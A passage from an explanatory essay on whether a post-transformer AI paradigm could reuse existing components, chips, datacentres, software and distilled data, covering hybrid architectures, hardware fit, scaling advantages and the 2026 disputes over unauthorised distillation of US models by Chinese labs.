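The training objective and the way the parts fit together were new. To test the objective, the researchers trained a conventional token-predicting model with the same video encoder and data. VL-JEPA performed better with half as many trainable weights. It needs a separate decoder to produce text, but can run it only when the meaning of a video changes. This reduced decoding operations 2.85-fold at similar quality.

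The researchers also replaced the Llama weights in the predictor with random ones. Accuracy on questions about images fell, while classification and retrieval improved slightly. The language-model weights therefore helped the system interpret questions but didn't help it match pictures to descriptions. VL-JEPA rejects token prediction, but it can still reuse parts of a language model because it works with the meanings of sentences. The Llama layers would be less useful in a world model that predicted only physical motion.

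### A robot built on a vision-language model

Robot developers reuse a larger component. π0, which the start-up Physical Intelligence introduced in 2024, builds on PaliGemma, a Google vision-language model with about 3 billion weights. PaliGemma lets the robot recognise objects and understand instructions. To produce movements, the developers added an "action expert", a network whose 300 million weights were set randomly before training. For each sequence of movements, this network takes random numbers and refines them over ten steps into 50 commands for the robot's joints. π0.6, from November 2025, keeps this design but uses a larger Google model.

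Physical Intelligence compared π0 with a smaller robot model of 470 million weights that had no vision-language pretraining. The smaller model did worse, especially at following instructions. Because the two models differ in size as well as pretraining, the comparison can't show how much the pretraining helped by itself.

Language models can also supply goals for systems that learn by trial and error. In a 2023 project called Eureka, researchers had GPT-4 write the programs that reward simulated robots during reinforcement learning. On most of the 29 tasks tested, the robots performed better with these rewards than with rewards written by human experts.

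### How weak components get used early

All the layer hybrids above share a feature that makes it easy to add something new. Information passes through the network as a running signal x, and each layer adds its own output f(x) to signals from earlier layers. In the simplest arrangement,

new x = x + f(x)

If a new layer contributes little, the signal passes through almost unchanged and the rest of the network keeps working. A developer can therefore put an unproven layer into a strong model and measure what it adds.

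Linear attention benefited from hybrid designs. It dates from 2020, and the *Kimi Linear* report acknowledges that it long did worse than ordinary attention in language models, even on short texts. Nobody would have had a reason to use a model made only of such layers until that weakness was overcome. In a hybrid, a quarter of the layers can provide exact recall while the others save memory. KDA scored poorly in the needle test, but it now makes up almost three-quarters of the layers that move information between tokens in Kimi K3.

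This tends to make progress gradual. Developers can adopt the new component for a small saving or slightly better scores, gain experience with it, and make each improvement in a product that already works. In another example, π0's action expert could be useful for folding laundry long before it could understand a spoken request, because PaliGemma already handles the request.

### When a hybrid does not help

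Sometimes the parts interfere with each other during training. Physical Intelligence found in 2025 that training an action expert, which generates a robot's movements, together with the vision-language model can damage what the older model knows. The expert starts out random, so the early corrections it sends back are poor and can degrade weights that were already good. Freezing the older model didn't work either, because it had not learned everything a robot needs from web images and text. The company instead blocked the expert's corrections from reaching the older model and trained that model on movements written as tokens. Developers may not always find such a workaround.

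The old component can also limit the whole system. In the memory formula, even perfect recurrent layers would not reduce the first term, so a hybrid that keeps a quarter of its attention layers can never use less than a quarter of the memory that full attention needs for stored tokens. Removing the remaining attention layers would avoid this limit but would also remove the exact recall that makes the hybrid useful. Similarly, an agent whose only reward is a language model's opinion can't reliably learn to do things the model can't judge. Eureka avoided this problem by checking whether the simulated robots completed their tasks.

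Finally, some components may be of little use until they are nearly complete. Suppose a language model uses a world model to check 50-step plans, and one wrong prediction spoils a check. If the world model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, only 8% of its checks will be sound, compared with 61% at 99% accuracy and 95% at 99.9%. But the 95% version would still check 77% of five-step plans correctly, so developers could use it for shorter problems first.

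A brain-like learner might not offer such easier problems. If its learning algorithm is missing an essential piece, it may learn nothing that a language model hasn't already learned, and connecting the two would not show how close it was to working. Greenblatt's prediction that early versions would run alongside language models depends on those versions being at least partly useful before the learner is finished.

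## Running a new paradigm on existing datacentres, chips and software

A learner that shares no components with a language model could still run in the same datacentres. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts xAI's Colossus 2 first among operating sites, at about 946 megawatts. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to a count that Tom's Hardware published after their first-quarter results. Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans.

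### What is specific to transformers

Little about a datacentre's land, grid connection or cooling is specific to transformer models. The grid connection supplies power and the cooling removes heat, whatever the chips are calculating.

Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar accelerators, such as Google's TPUs. They can run almost any program, but they are far better at multiplying large matrices (tables of numbers) than at anything else. Transformers and most other neural networks consist mostly of such multiplications.

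Engineers choose a datacentre's memory and network to suit current models. To generate a token, AI chips have to move a language model's active weights from memory to their arithmetic circuits, so they carry large amounts of fast, expensive memory. During training, thousands of chips have to exchange corrections to the weights over the network. A state-space model needs less memory than a transformer for long texts, while a learner that kept different weights for every user would need more.

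The most specialised part of an ordinary datacentre is the low-level software. This includes kernels, small programs that specify how a chip carries out one operation. Engineers have spent years tuning the kernels for attention. A new operation needs new kernels, and until somebody writes good ones, it may run many times slower than the chip allows.

| Part | Link to transformers | Value to a different paradigm |
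|---|---|---|
| Land, grid connection, cooling | Hardly any | Almost full |
| GPUs and TPUs | Best at large matrix multiplications | High if the successor also relies on these |
| Memory and network | Sized for current models | Depends on what the successor stores and exchanges |
| Kernels | Tuned operation by operation | Low for new operations |
| Chips for transformers alone | Complete | Little or none |
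| Chips for a single model | Complete, down to the weights | None |

### Why a fast chip can run a method slowly

A chip can only calculate with numbers that have arrived from memory. Its speed is therefore at most

speed = min(P, B × I)

where P is its peak number of operations per second, B is how many numbers per second it can fetch or store, and I is how many operations the program performs for each of those numbers. Take a chip with P = 10¹⁵ and B = 2 × 10¹², which are round figures in the range of recent GPUs. It reaches its peak only if I is at least 500.

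Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns takes about 2n³ operations, and the chip has to read or write 3n² numbers. I, the number of operations per number moved, is 2n/3, or about 2,700 when n is 4,096, so the arithmetic circuits stay busy. Adding the same two matrices takes only n² operations for the same 3n² numbers, so I falls to one third and the chip runs at less than 0.1% of its peak.

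A skilled programmer can often get round the memory limit by performing several steps while the numbers are still on the chip. But GPUs also have separate circuits for matrix multiplication. According to Nvidia's specifications, these circuits on its A100 perform 16 times as many operations per second as the general-purpose ones. A method that can't use them may start with a 16-fold disadvantage.

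*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes a research idea as winning the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks lost this lottery for decades. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were poor at matrix multiplication, and most specialised AI machines of the time were built for logic-based programs. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

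Hooker's more recent example of a loser is the capsule network, which was meant to handle rotated objects better than convolutional networks do. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and TPUs. Nobody knows how good capsule networks would have become on suitable chips, and Hooker admits that such counterfactuals are hard to establish. According to her essay, a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so most researchers treat the hardware as fixed and change their ideas to suit it.

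*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to generative AI, suggesting that hardware optimised for transformers could hold back text diffusion. This example is not very convincing, because most diffusion language models are transformers, and they do more arithmetic for each weight they fetch because they can settle many tokens in one pass. Such hardware is much more likely to hold back a method that updates its state one small step at a time.

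### Mamba-2, a design that changed to fit the chip

The first Mamba, from 2023, was such a method. It was selective, meaning that what it kept in its state could vary from token to token. According to *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), selectivity "solved an expressivity problem and created a hardware problem". How the state faded now changed at every token, so the model had to carry the state forward through the text with an operation called a scan, which doesn't use the matrix circuits.

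Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, solved this by giving up a little flexibility. In the first Mamba, each component of the state could fade at its own rate. In Mamba-2, everything in the state fades by the same factor a at each token. With the queries, keys and values of linear attention, the first three outputs are

y₁ = (q₁·k₁)v₁

y₂ = a₂(q₂·k₁)v₁ + (q₂·k₂)v₂

y₃ = a₃a₂(q₃·k₁)v₁ + a₃(q₃·k₂)v₂ + (q₃·k₃)v₃

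Because a is a single number, it can be factored out of each product q·k. The chip can compute all these products in one matrix multiplication, scale each by its fading factor, and multiply the resulting table by the values in a second matrix multiplication. If every component had its own rate, the factors would be inside the products and this method would not work.

The complete table would grow with the square of the text's length, as it does in attention, so Mamba-2 divides the text into blocks. It uses a table within each block and passes the state from one block to the next. With blocks of 256 tokens, a text of 16,384 tokens needs 64 small tables with 4.2 million entries in total, instead of one table with 268 million. The state moves 63 times between blocks instead of 16,383 times between tokens.

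The new version ran two to eight times as fast as the first Mamba's carefully tuned kernel and could have a state eight times as large with little slowdown. It became faster than a well-optimised version of attention at sequence lengths of about 2,000 tokens and was six times as fast at 16,000. Dao and Gu also rearranged the layer so that a standard technique for splitting transformers across several chips would work with half as many synchronisation pauses. Despite the loss of flexibility, a Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion weights did better on standard tests than a first-generation Mamba of similar size trained on the same amount of text.

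When NVIDIA put state-space layers into its Nemotron models, it chose this version, which suits NVIDIA's chips. This kind of selection makes infrastructure look easier to inherit than it would be for an arbitrary new idea, because ideas that fit it badly rarely get far enough to be noticed. But the concession can be temporary. Moonshot's KDA layer went back to separate fading rates and uses a more complicated block method to keep the matrix circuits busy.

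### How much of the software AI can write

Dao and Gu had to rework their algorithm and write a new kernel for it. AI systems can now do some of this work. Google DeepMind (2025) described *AlphaEvolve*, an agent in which language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score them, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. The agent made an important matrix-multiplication kernel for Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. This took days of automated experiments, while experts would have needed weeks.

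That is a modest gain, but engineers had already tuned the kernel, and coding agents have become much stronger since. A successor's first kernels would have far more room for improvement. The task also suits AI systems because a program can check a fast kernel's output against that of a slow, simple version of the same operation, and time both. The lack of written material about a new paradigm would hurt less here than in research generally, since the agent can learn from these tests.

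But Mamba-2 would have failed a test of this sort, because it doesn't compute the same thing as the first Mamba. Dao and Gu had to guess that a slightly different operation would be good enough, then train models to find out. AI systems could do this work too, but they would need a training run to test each candidate. The AlphaEvolve result therefore suggests that the software gap will soon be small for a new operation that fits the chips, but it is weaker evidence about operations that fit badly.

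### Chips for one design, or for one model

Some companies have gone further and built chips that give up flexibility for speed. Etched, a Californian start-up, announced a chip called Sohu in 2024 with the transformer architecture built into its circuits, so it could not run convolutional networks or LSTMs. Etched described this as a bet and said its chips would be useless if state-space models or any other new architecture replaced transformers.

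Etched, which once advertised that its chips could run only transformers, now advertises that they can run other architectures too. In June 2026, Etched (2026) presented a working chip that runs Mamba as well as transformers such as Llama. The company shipped its first rack to the trading firm Jane Street in July, and said in August that its systems were already running "non-transformer designs". All of this comes from its press releases. Etched presumably added this support because customers with over $1 billion in contracts want some protection against a change of architecture.

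Taalas, a Canadian start-up, makes a much more specialised chip. Its first, the HC1, runs a single small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose weights are permanently etched into the silicon. According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, modern AI chips spend about 90% of their energy moving data, and a chip that stores each weight where the multiplication happens avoids most of that. By Taalas's own account, the HC1 produces about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, nearly nine times as fast as the previous leader. A small amount of ordinary memory holds the text and minor adjustments to the model.

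To change the model, the customer needs a new chip, which takes about two months to make, according to the Russian news report *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026). The same report says AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, is paying up to $2.9 billion for Taalas, almost half of it conditional. AMD completed the purchase in November 2026. It plans to develop systems that combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs, according to DQ Channels' *AMD acquires Taalas to sharpen its AI inference edge*.

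An HC1 would be useless to any successor, even next year's transformer. The manufacturing method might still be useful for a successor with fixed weights, but someone would first have to design circuits for its operations. An agent that kept learning from experience could use neither, because its weights would never be final. Both start-ups also sell hardware for running models, not training them, so if such chips replaced GPUs on a large scale, less of the world's computing capacity would be available to train something new.

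Even makers of unconventional chips adapt to existing models and hardware. Extropic's Z1 chip computes with random signals, and the company expects such chips to eventually lead to an entirely new kind of model. But Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) adapts transformer-like models to the Z1 and divides the work between the Z1 and GPUs, because so many GPUs are already installed. The company claims over 100 times the energy efficiency of GPUs, by its own measurement.

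### An advantage that grows with the size of the run

Existing datacentres would also let a successor's developers start at a scale that the transformer's developers took years to reach. This head start matters most if the successor's advantage grows with compute, as the transformer's did.

Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs with between 1.6 million and 29 million weights on the same web text. They subtracted the part of the error that no model could remove and found that the rest fell in proportion to C^−0.067 for LSTMs and C^−0.093 for modern transformers, where C is the training compute. To match an LSTM trained with compute C, a transformer therefore needs an amount proportional to

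C^(0.067/0.093) = C^0.72

The newer transformer's advantage over the LSTM, measured as the LSTM's compute divided by the transformer's, grows as C^0.28. For a transformer built to an older recipe, it grows as C^0.25. Nearly all the changes developers made between the two recipes improved the transformer by a fixed factor and barely changed the exponent.

In the current version of the paper, the measured advantage rises from 7.9-fold at a weak level of performance to 29-fold at a stronger one. Extrapolation gives about 77-fold at the compute typical of 2017 and 352-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the typical budget of a notable model in 2023. At 10²³ FLOP, the same extrapolation gives several hundredfold, far below the 20,000-fold implied by an earlier version.

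Such large revisions are a reason to be cautious about extrapolating. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the innovations they considered give a combined 3,360-fold gain at the 2023 budget. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction would put that total anywhere from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. They also found little published advice on scaling up LSTMs, so better settings might close part of the gap.

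Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* accepts the main finding but adds some reservations. The experiments measure how well models predict text, which isn't useful in itself. Reinforcement learning probably also works better at larger scale, but no study has produced a clean scaling curve for it. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, may be another scale-dependent improvement. Gundlach and colleagues count them as a constant 2-fold gain, while two other studies estimate 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and 20-fold at 10²⁰. Those two estimates differ widely, but in both studies the gain grows with compute.

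Forethought argues that an improvement such as a new paradigm has a larger effect the later someone discovers it, because more compute will be available by then. Compute that already exists when a better method arrives is called a hardware overhang.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose a successor ties with the incumbent at 10²⁰ FLOP, and its advantage is

(C/10²⁰)^0.25

where C is the incumbent's training compute.

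| Incumbent's compute (FLOP) | Successor's advantage | Compute the successor needs to match it (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 0.3x | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 10²⁰ | 1x | 10²⁰ |
| 10²² | 3x | 3.2 × 10²¹ |
| 10²⁴ | 10x | 10²³ |
| 10²⁶ | 32x | 3.2 × 10²⁴ |

The compute used for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, moving from 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP would take six and a half years, and the advantage would rise from 3-fold to 32-fold over that time. A lab that already owns the larger cluster can make that increase in one run. A successor trained with the full 10²⁶ FLOP matches an incumbent trained with 10²⁸, a hundred times as much.

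In this example the successor would look like a failure in tests at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some methods may be worse than the standard ones at small scale and better at large scale. Badly suited hardware would make such methods even harder to spot. If the successor could not use the matrix circuits and ran each operation 16 times slower, it would be about five times slower overall than the incumbent at 10²² FLOP and twice as fast at 10²⁶, so a researcher with a small budget would have good reason to abandon it.

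### From invention to use

*New Paradigms Won't Save You* claims that scaling up took most of the five years from the transformer to ChatGPT. If so, any frontier lab willing to bet on a new paradigm could now skip most of that delay.

The first three years fit this account well. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, estimated that training its larger model took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown and colleagues, 2020) gave a figure of 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-3, about 14,000 times as much. That increase required money, chips and software for running thousands of chips together, all of which now exist.

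The next two and a half years fit less well. Much of what was new about ChatGPT was its training on human feedback, which Alexander lists as a separate landmark. A successor that writes text could probably reuse this method, but a world model would need another way to become useful to the public.

Developers also spent part of the five years learning how to scale, and some of what they learned was wrong. In 2020, OpenAI researchers used fairly small experiments to work out how to divide extra compute between a bigger model and more text. For 10,000 times as much compute, their rule would make the model about 830 times larger and the training text about 12 times longer. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that both should grow at about the same rate, or roughly 100-fold each. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, following the older rule wastes compute by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.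 If the formula is extended to 10²⁶ FLOP, the factor rises to around 100, enough to cancel the successor's 32-fold advantage in the invented example. A lab that took a design nobody had scaled before to full size in one run could easily make a similar mistake.

It would be safer to increase the size in steps, and the steps are now short. The time for a training run is

T = C / (n × P × u)

where n is the number of chips, P is the peak speed of each, and u is the fraction of that peak that the program actually reaches. With 100,000 chips, a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second and u = 40%, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about seven hours, 10²⁵ takes three days, and 10²⁶ takes 29 days. A lab could make a hundred test runs at 10²⁴ FLOP in the time of one run at full size.

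This supports Alexander's claim, provided the software works. If poor kernels limit the new method to 4% of peak instead of 40%, the full run takes most of a year. Unexpected faults also cause delays, as MiniMax found with the immature software for linear attention. Preparing the data could take even longer for a successor that needs video or easier practice tasks, while one that trains on ordinary web text could start at once.

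A lab with 100,000 chips is also probably using most of them to serve customers or to train its next language model. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, using all 100,000 for 29 days would cost about $140 million. A leading lab can afford that, but it would want good evidence from smaller runs first. Alexander himself expects that labs won't take the risk while language models keep improving with scale.

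Recent changes of layer are the closest thing to a direct test of how quickly a new design can reach large-scale use. Dao and Gu published Mamba-2 in May 2024, and NVIDIA based its Nemotron 3 models on it the following year. Moonshot introduced KDA in 2025 and used it in Kimi K3 in 2026. For a successor this close to the transformer, one or two years from invention to large-scale use seems realistic. A new way of learning would probably take longer, mostly because researchers would have to work out how to train it. Building datacentres would add very little time.

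### If training needs little compute

If Byrnes is right that a brain-like learner would not need a datacentre to train, datacentres would still limit how many copies could run afterwards. If each copy used one chip and a kilowatt of power, including cooling, a site the size of Colossus 2 could run over 900,000 copies. The overhang would produce a sudden increase in the number of AI workers rather than a single, much more capable model.

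The number of copies would depend heavily on whether they kept learning. A language model's users all share the same weights, so a chip can fetch each weight once and use it for hundreds of conversations. Copies that learned from their own experience would soon have different weights, and the chip would have to fetch a separate set for each one.

Suppose a learner has 10 billion weights and uses each one 20 times a second, with two operations per use. That takes 4 × 10¹¹ operations per second, so the chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ has enough arithmetic for 2,500 copies. But copies that learn separately have different weights, so each needs its own 2 × 10¹¹ numbers per second from memory. The chip can deliver only 2 × 10¹², enough for 10 copies. Identical copies can share each weight read from memory, so today's datacentres would be much better at running identical copies of a learner that has finished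 learning than at running copies that each keep learning separately.

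## Who has access to the assets

The size of a successor's head start depends on who builds it, because a start-up can't convert weights it doesn't have, and a university can't train on a cluster that a company keeps fully occupied with its own work. The table compares a leading lab such as OpenAI or Anthropic, a start-up with about $1 billion such as LeCun's or Silver's, and an academic group.

| Asset | Leading lab | Well-funded start-up | Academic group |
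|---|---|---|---|
| Private data and environments | Its own, plus what it buys | What it can buy or commission | Mostly public collections |
| Full teacher probabilities | From its own models and open ones | From open models | From open models small enough to run |
| Complete reasoning traces | From its own models and open ones | From open models | From open models, or traces that others publish |
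| Frontier weights | Its own | None | None |
| Open weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the largest are hard to run |
| Large clusters | Yes, though mostly busy | Rented, for as long as the money lasts | Rarely |

The entries for the start-up and the academic group are inferences from what companies sell and publish, and individual cases will differ. Even a leading lab has only its own secrets, so OpenAI can't convert Claude. But the gap between a leading lab and the start-up is large in private data alone. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending $1 billion on environments in a single year, which would use up the start-up's entire budget.

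### What the labs hold back

Most leading labs keep their weights on their own servers and let customers send questions and receive answers. Outsiders therefore can't convert the weights or reuse a few layers as components, the way VL-JEPA did with layers from Llama. Customers also don't get the full probabilities over the vocabulary, so a student model has to learn from sampled text.

The labs also hide part of that text. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes "protected reasoning", the model's internal record of how it worked through a task. Customers may see a summary of this record, or only the answer. OpenAI says the full record can reveal information left out of the answer and help others reproduce the model's abilities.

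Terms of service restrict what customers may do with the text they do receive. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation, reports that OpenAI restricts the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and that Anthropic restricts training competing systems without its permission. As described there, the restrictions apply to competing models whatever their architecture, so a start-up that distilled Claude into a state-space model would have the same problem as one that distilled it into another transformer. Distillation itself is legal, and the labs routinely do it with their own models.

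Some developers can't become customers. Anthropic, for example, doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. A lab could go further and reserve its best model for itself or a few chosen customers.

### The dispute over unauthorised distillation

Weights that a lab keeps secret stay secret unless somebody steals them, but terms of service work only if the lab can detect and stop violations. In 2026, American labs claimed that Chinese competitors were violating their terms on a huge scale.

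OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs in a memo to US lawmakers, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* (2026). Less than two weeks later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million unauthorised exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Most of the activity concerned programming, reasoning and using software tools. DeepSeek also allegedly had Claude grade answers, which would provide rewards for reinforcement learning as well as text to imitate.

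In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation against Alibaba in a letter to US senators, eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026) reported. Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. By September, Anthropic was attributing more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, and it named seven Chinese labs in all, WDEZ reported. The two periods overlap, so adding the two figures for Alibaba could count some exchanges twice.

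OpenAI's September allegation concerned protected reasoning. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, OpenAI saw up to 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and later found over 15,000 users making similar requests. OpenAI linked a core group to Moonshot but wasn't sure that everyone involved belonged to the same operation. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that the company gave no hard evidence for the link. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so the requests from 24 and 25 July came too late to help train the released model.

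Moonshot had already told Chinese media that K3's improvements came from changes to its architecture, not distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). At talks with the US Commerce Department in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing specific.

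The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

A rough calculation supports the more modest view. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, or about 7,700 per exchange. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but it is about 0.3% of the 36 trillion tokens on which Alibaba pretrained Qwen3-8B. At the same length per exchange, the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek would come to about 1.2 billion tokens. Epoch AI considers about 4 billion enough to distil DeepSeek's own reasoning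 model, R1, into another model. DeepSeek may have collected more elsewhere.

### What governments did

According to the think tank CNAS (2026), an April memorandum from the White House's science office described deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns by foreign entities based mainly in China. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and additions to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations on it (Khaleej Times, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

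Then in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), and called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. But by mid-October the US government had put no company on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

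The strongest measure, in force since 19 November, requires exporters to have a licence to send advanced American chips to any datacentre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, 750 of them would take 39 days to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP and more than ten years to complete one of 10²⁶. A company limited to 750 H100s could test and convert models but not pretrain a frontier model. Guidance issued on 1 December gave some datacentre operators that already serve Chinese-headquartered companies until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission.

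Restrictions on outputs and on chips affect different stages of development. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation slow post-training in the near term, while limits on remote computing hinder the large pretraining runs behind new flagship models. The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, appears to have had trouble with both. It missed a November target for GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, and the chip rule could delay the model into 2027, according to anonymous sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

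### Open weights after a few months

Developers who can't get a closed model's weights can wait for an open model to reach the same level. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The difference was 8 points on its index, which combines many benchmarks, or about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

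When a developer releases a good open model, anyone with enough hardware can calculate its full token probabilities, record its complete reasoning, convert its layers or use some of them as components. But developers seldom publish their private data and environments with the weights, and some licences restrict how others may use the model.

The lag may be longer than four months. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at 6–7 months in cyber capabilities and about 7 months in reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. A lag in months also doesn't show how much better the best closed model is. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index in June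 2026, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model already scored 60.

For most successors, a delay of four to seven months is still short compared with the year or more between invention and large-scale use. An outsider's starting point would keep improving during that time.

The greater danger is losing the supply of strong open models. In August 2026, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that people pay Anthropic for. Z.ai and Moonshot, which make these models, are also targets of the distillation allegations and the chip rule. If they fall further behind, so will the models that academics and start-ups everywhere, including in the United States, build on. Companies can also stop publishing their weights. Meta released the Llama weights for others to use,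 then offered its 2026 model Muse Spark only as a service.

### How far distillation can make up for compute

Outsiders usually have less compute as well as worse teacher models. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation probably cuts the compute needed several-fold, but not tenfold. A threefold saving, for example, would shrink a tenfold disadvantage to about 3.3-fold.

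The evidence varies with the test. DeepSeek used the outputs of R1 to train versions of Alibaba's older Qwen2.5 models:

| Model | Active weights | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Broader mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
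| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The student with 7 billion weights comes within five points of its teacher on MATH but trails it by more than 22 points on GPQA. The apparent saving of several orders of magnitude in pretraining compute therefore depends on judging the student by MATH alone. A successor distilled in this way could match its teacher on the benchmarks its developers chose and still be much weaker elsewhere.

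Epoch AI gives more weight to models tested across many subjects. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other improvements, so distillation must account for only part of the saving. Epoch AI notes that strong reasoning usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning. An outsider with a good teacher model would therefore still need training environments and the compute to use them.

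A leading lab can also distil, using a better teacher model and that model's full output probabilities. Distillation helps an outsider catch up with what the lab has already released, but it could give the lab's own successor model a larger head start.

### Do the incumbent firms win even if their method loses?

So today's leading firms would probably benefit most from inheritance, even if somebody else's idea replaced the transformer. Mary Tripsas's *Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction* (1997) describes a precedent in the typesetting machine industry, which moved between 1886 and 1990 from casting letters in hot metal to forming them with light, and later with lasers. The established manufacturers' new machines were often worse than those of newcomers, but the firms survived changes of technology when assets such as their font libraries kept their value. A printer who wanted a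 particular typeface still had to go to the firm that owned it.

Private data and environments would be a leading lab's most useful assets to carry over if the successor changed only the layers or the training objective. The lab could convert its own frontier model, train it further in environments that nobody else has, and sell the result to existing customers. Much of that private material would lose its value if the successor were a world model or an agent that learns from experience, but the lab would still have its clusters. Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, describes the company's chips and datacentres as its moat.

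Others can rent chips, however. The price of Nvidia's B300 was $7.19 an hour in late November 2026, according to a market index that The Business Times cites. If a chip sustains 10¹⁵ operations per second, an assumed round figure, training runs would cost roughly this much:

| Training run (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 2,800 | $20,000 |
| 10²⁴ | 280,000 | $2 million |
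| 10²⁵ | 2.8 million | $20 million |
| 10²⁶ | 28 million | $200 million |

At this rate, converting an 8-billion-weight model by Amazon's Priming method would cost around $14,000 for about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP. Many academic groups could afford that. A start-up with $1 billion could pay for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and many experiments beforehand. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would alone take a fifth of its money, and labs typically use more compute for experiments than for final runs. The start-up would also need about 39,000 chips for a month, and might not find that many at the listed price.

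The start-up also has a stronger motive to try. Suppose, using invented figures, that a lab earns $10 billion a year from language models, and a successor would replace them and earn $12 billion. Launching the successor would gain the lab only $2 billion a year, but it would gain a start-up the full $12 billion. The lab therefore has a reason to delay, but only while it believes that nobody else is close. If a competitor is about to launch anyway, waiting could cost the lab the $10 billion a year it already earns.

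Size discourages experiments in another way. Epoch AI suggests that frontier labs tend to stick to proven recipes because a failed run costs them many times more, while labs with little compute have to gamble on methods that might save a lot of it. Moonshot's early use of KDA in a large model fits this. But Epoch AI points out that the transformer and the first reasoning models came from Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of compute.

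An outsider that succeeded might not stay ahead for long. Several other labs had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing its first, and a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months. Leading labs can copy outsiders in the same way, with more compute. If the successor were a new layer or training objective, a leading lab would probably overtake its inventor within about a year of learning how it worked, because the lab could combine the idea with better weights and data.

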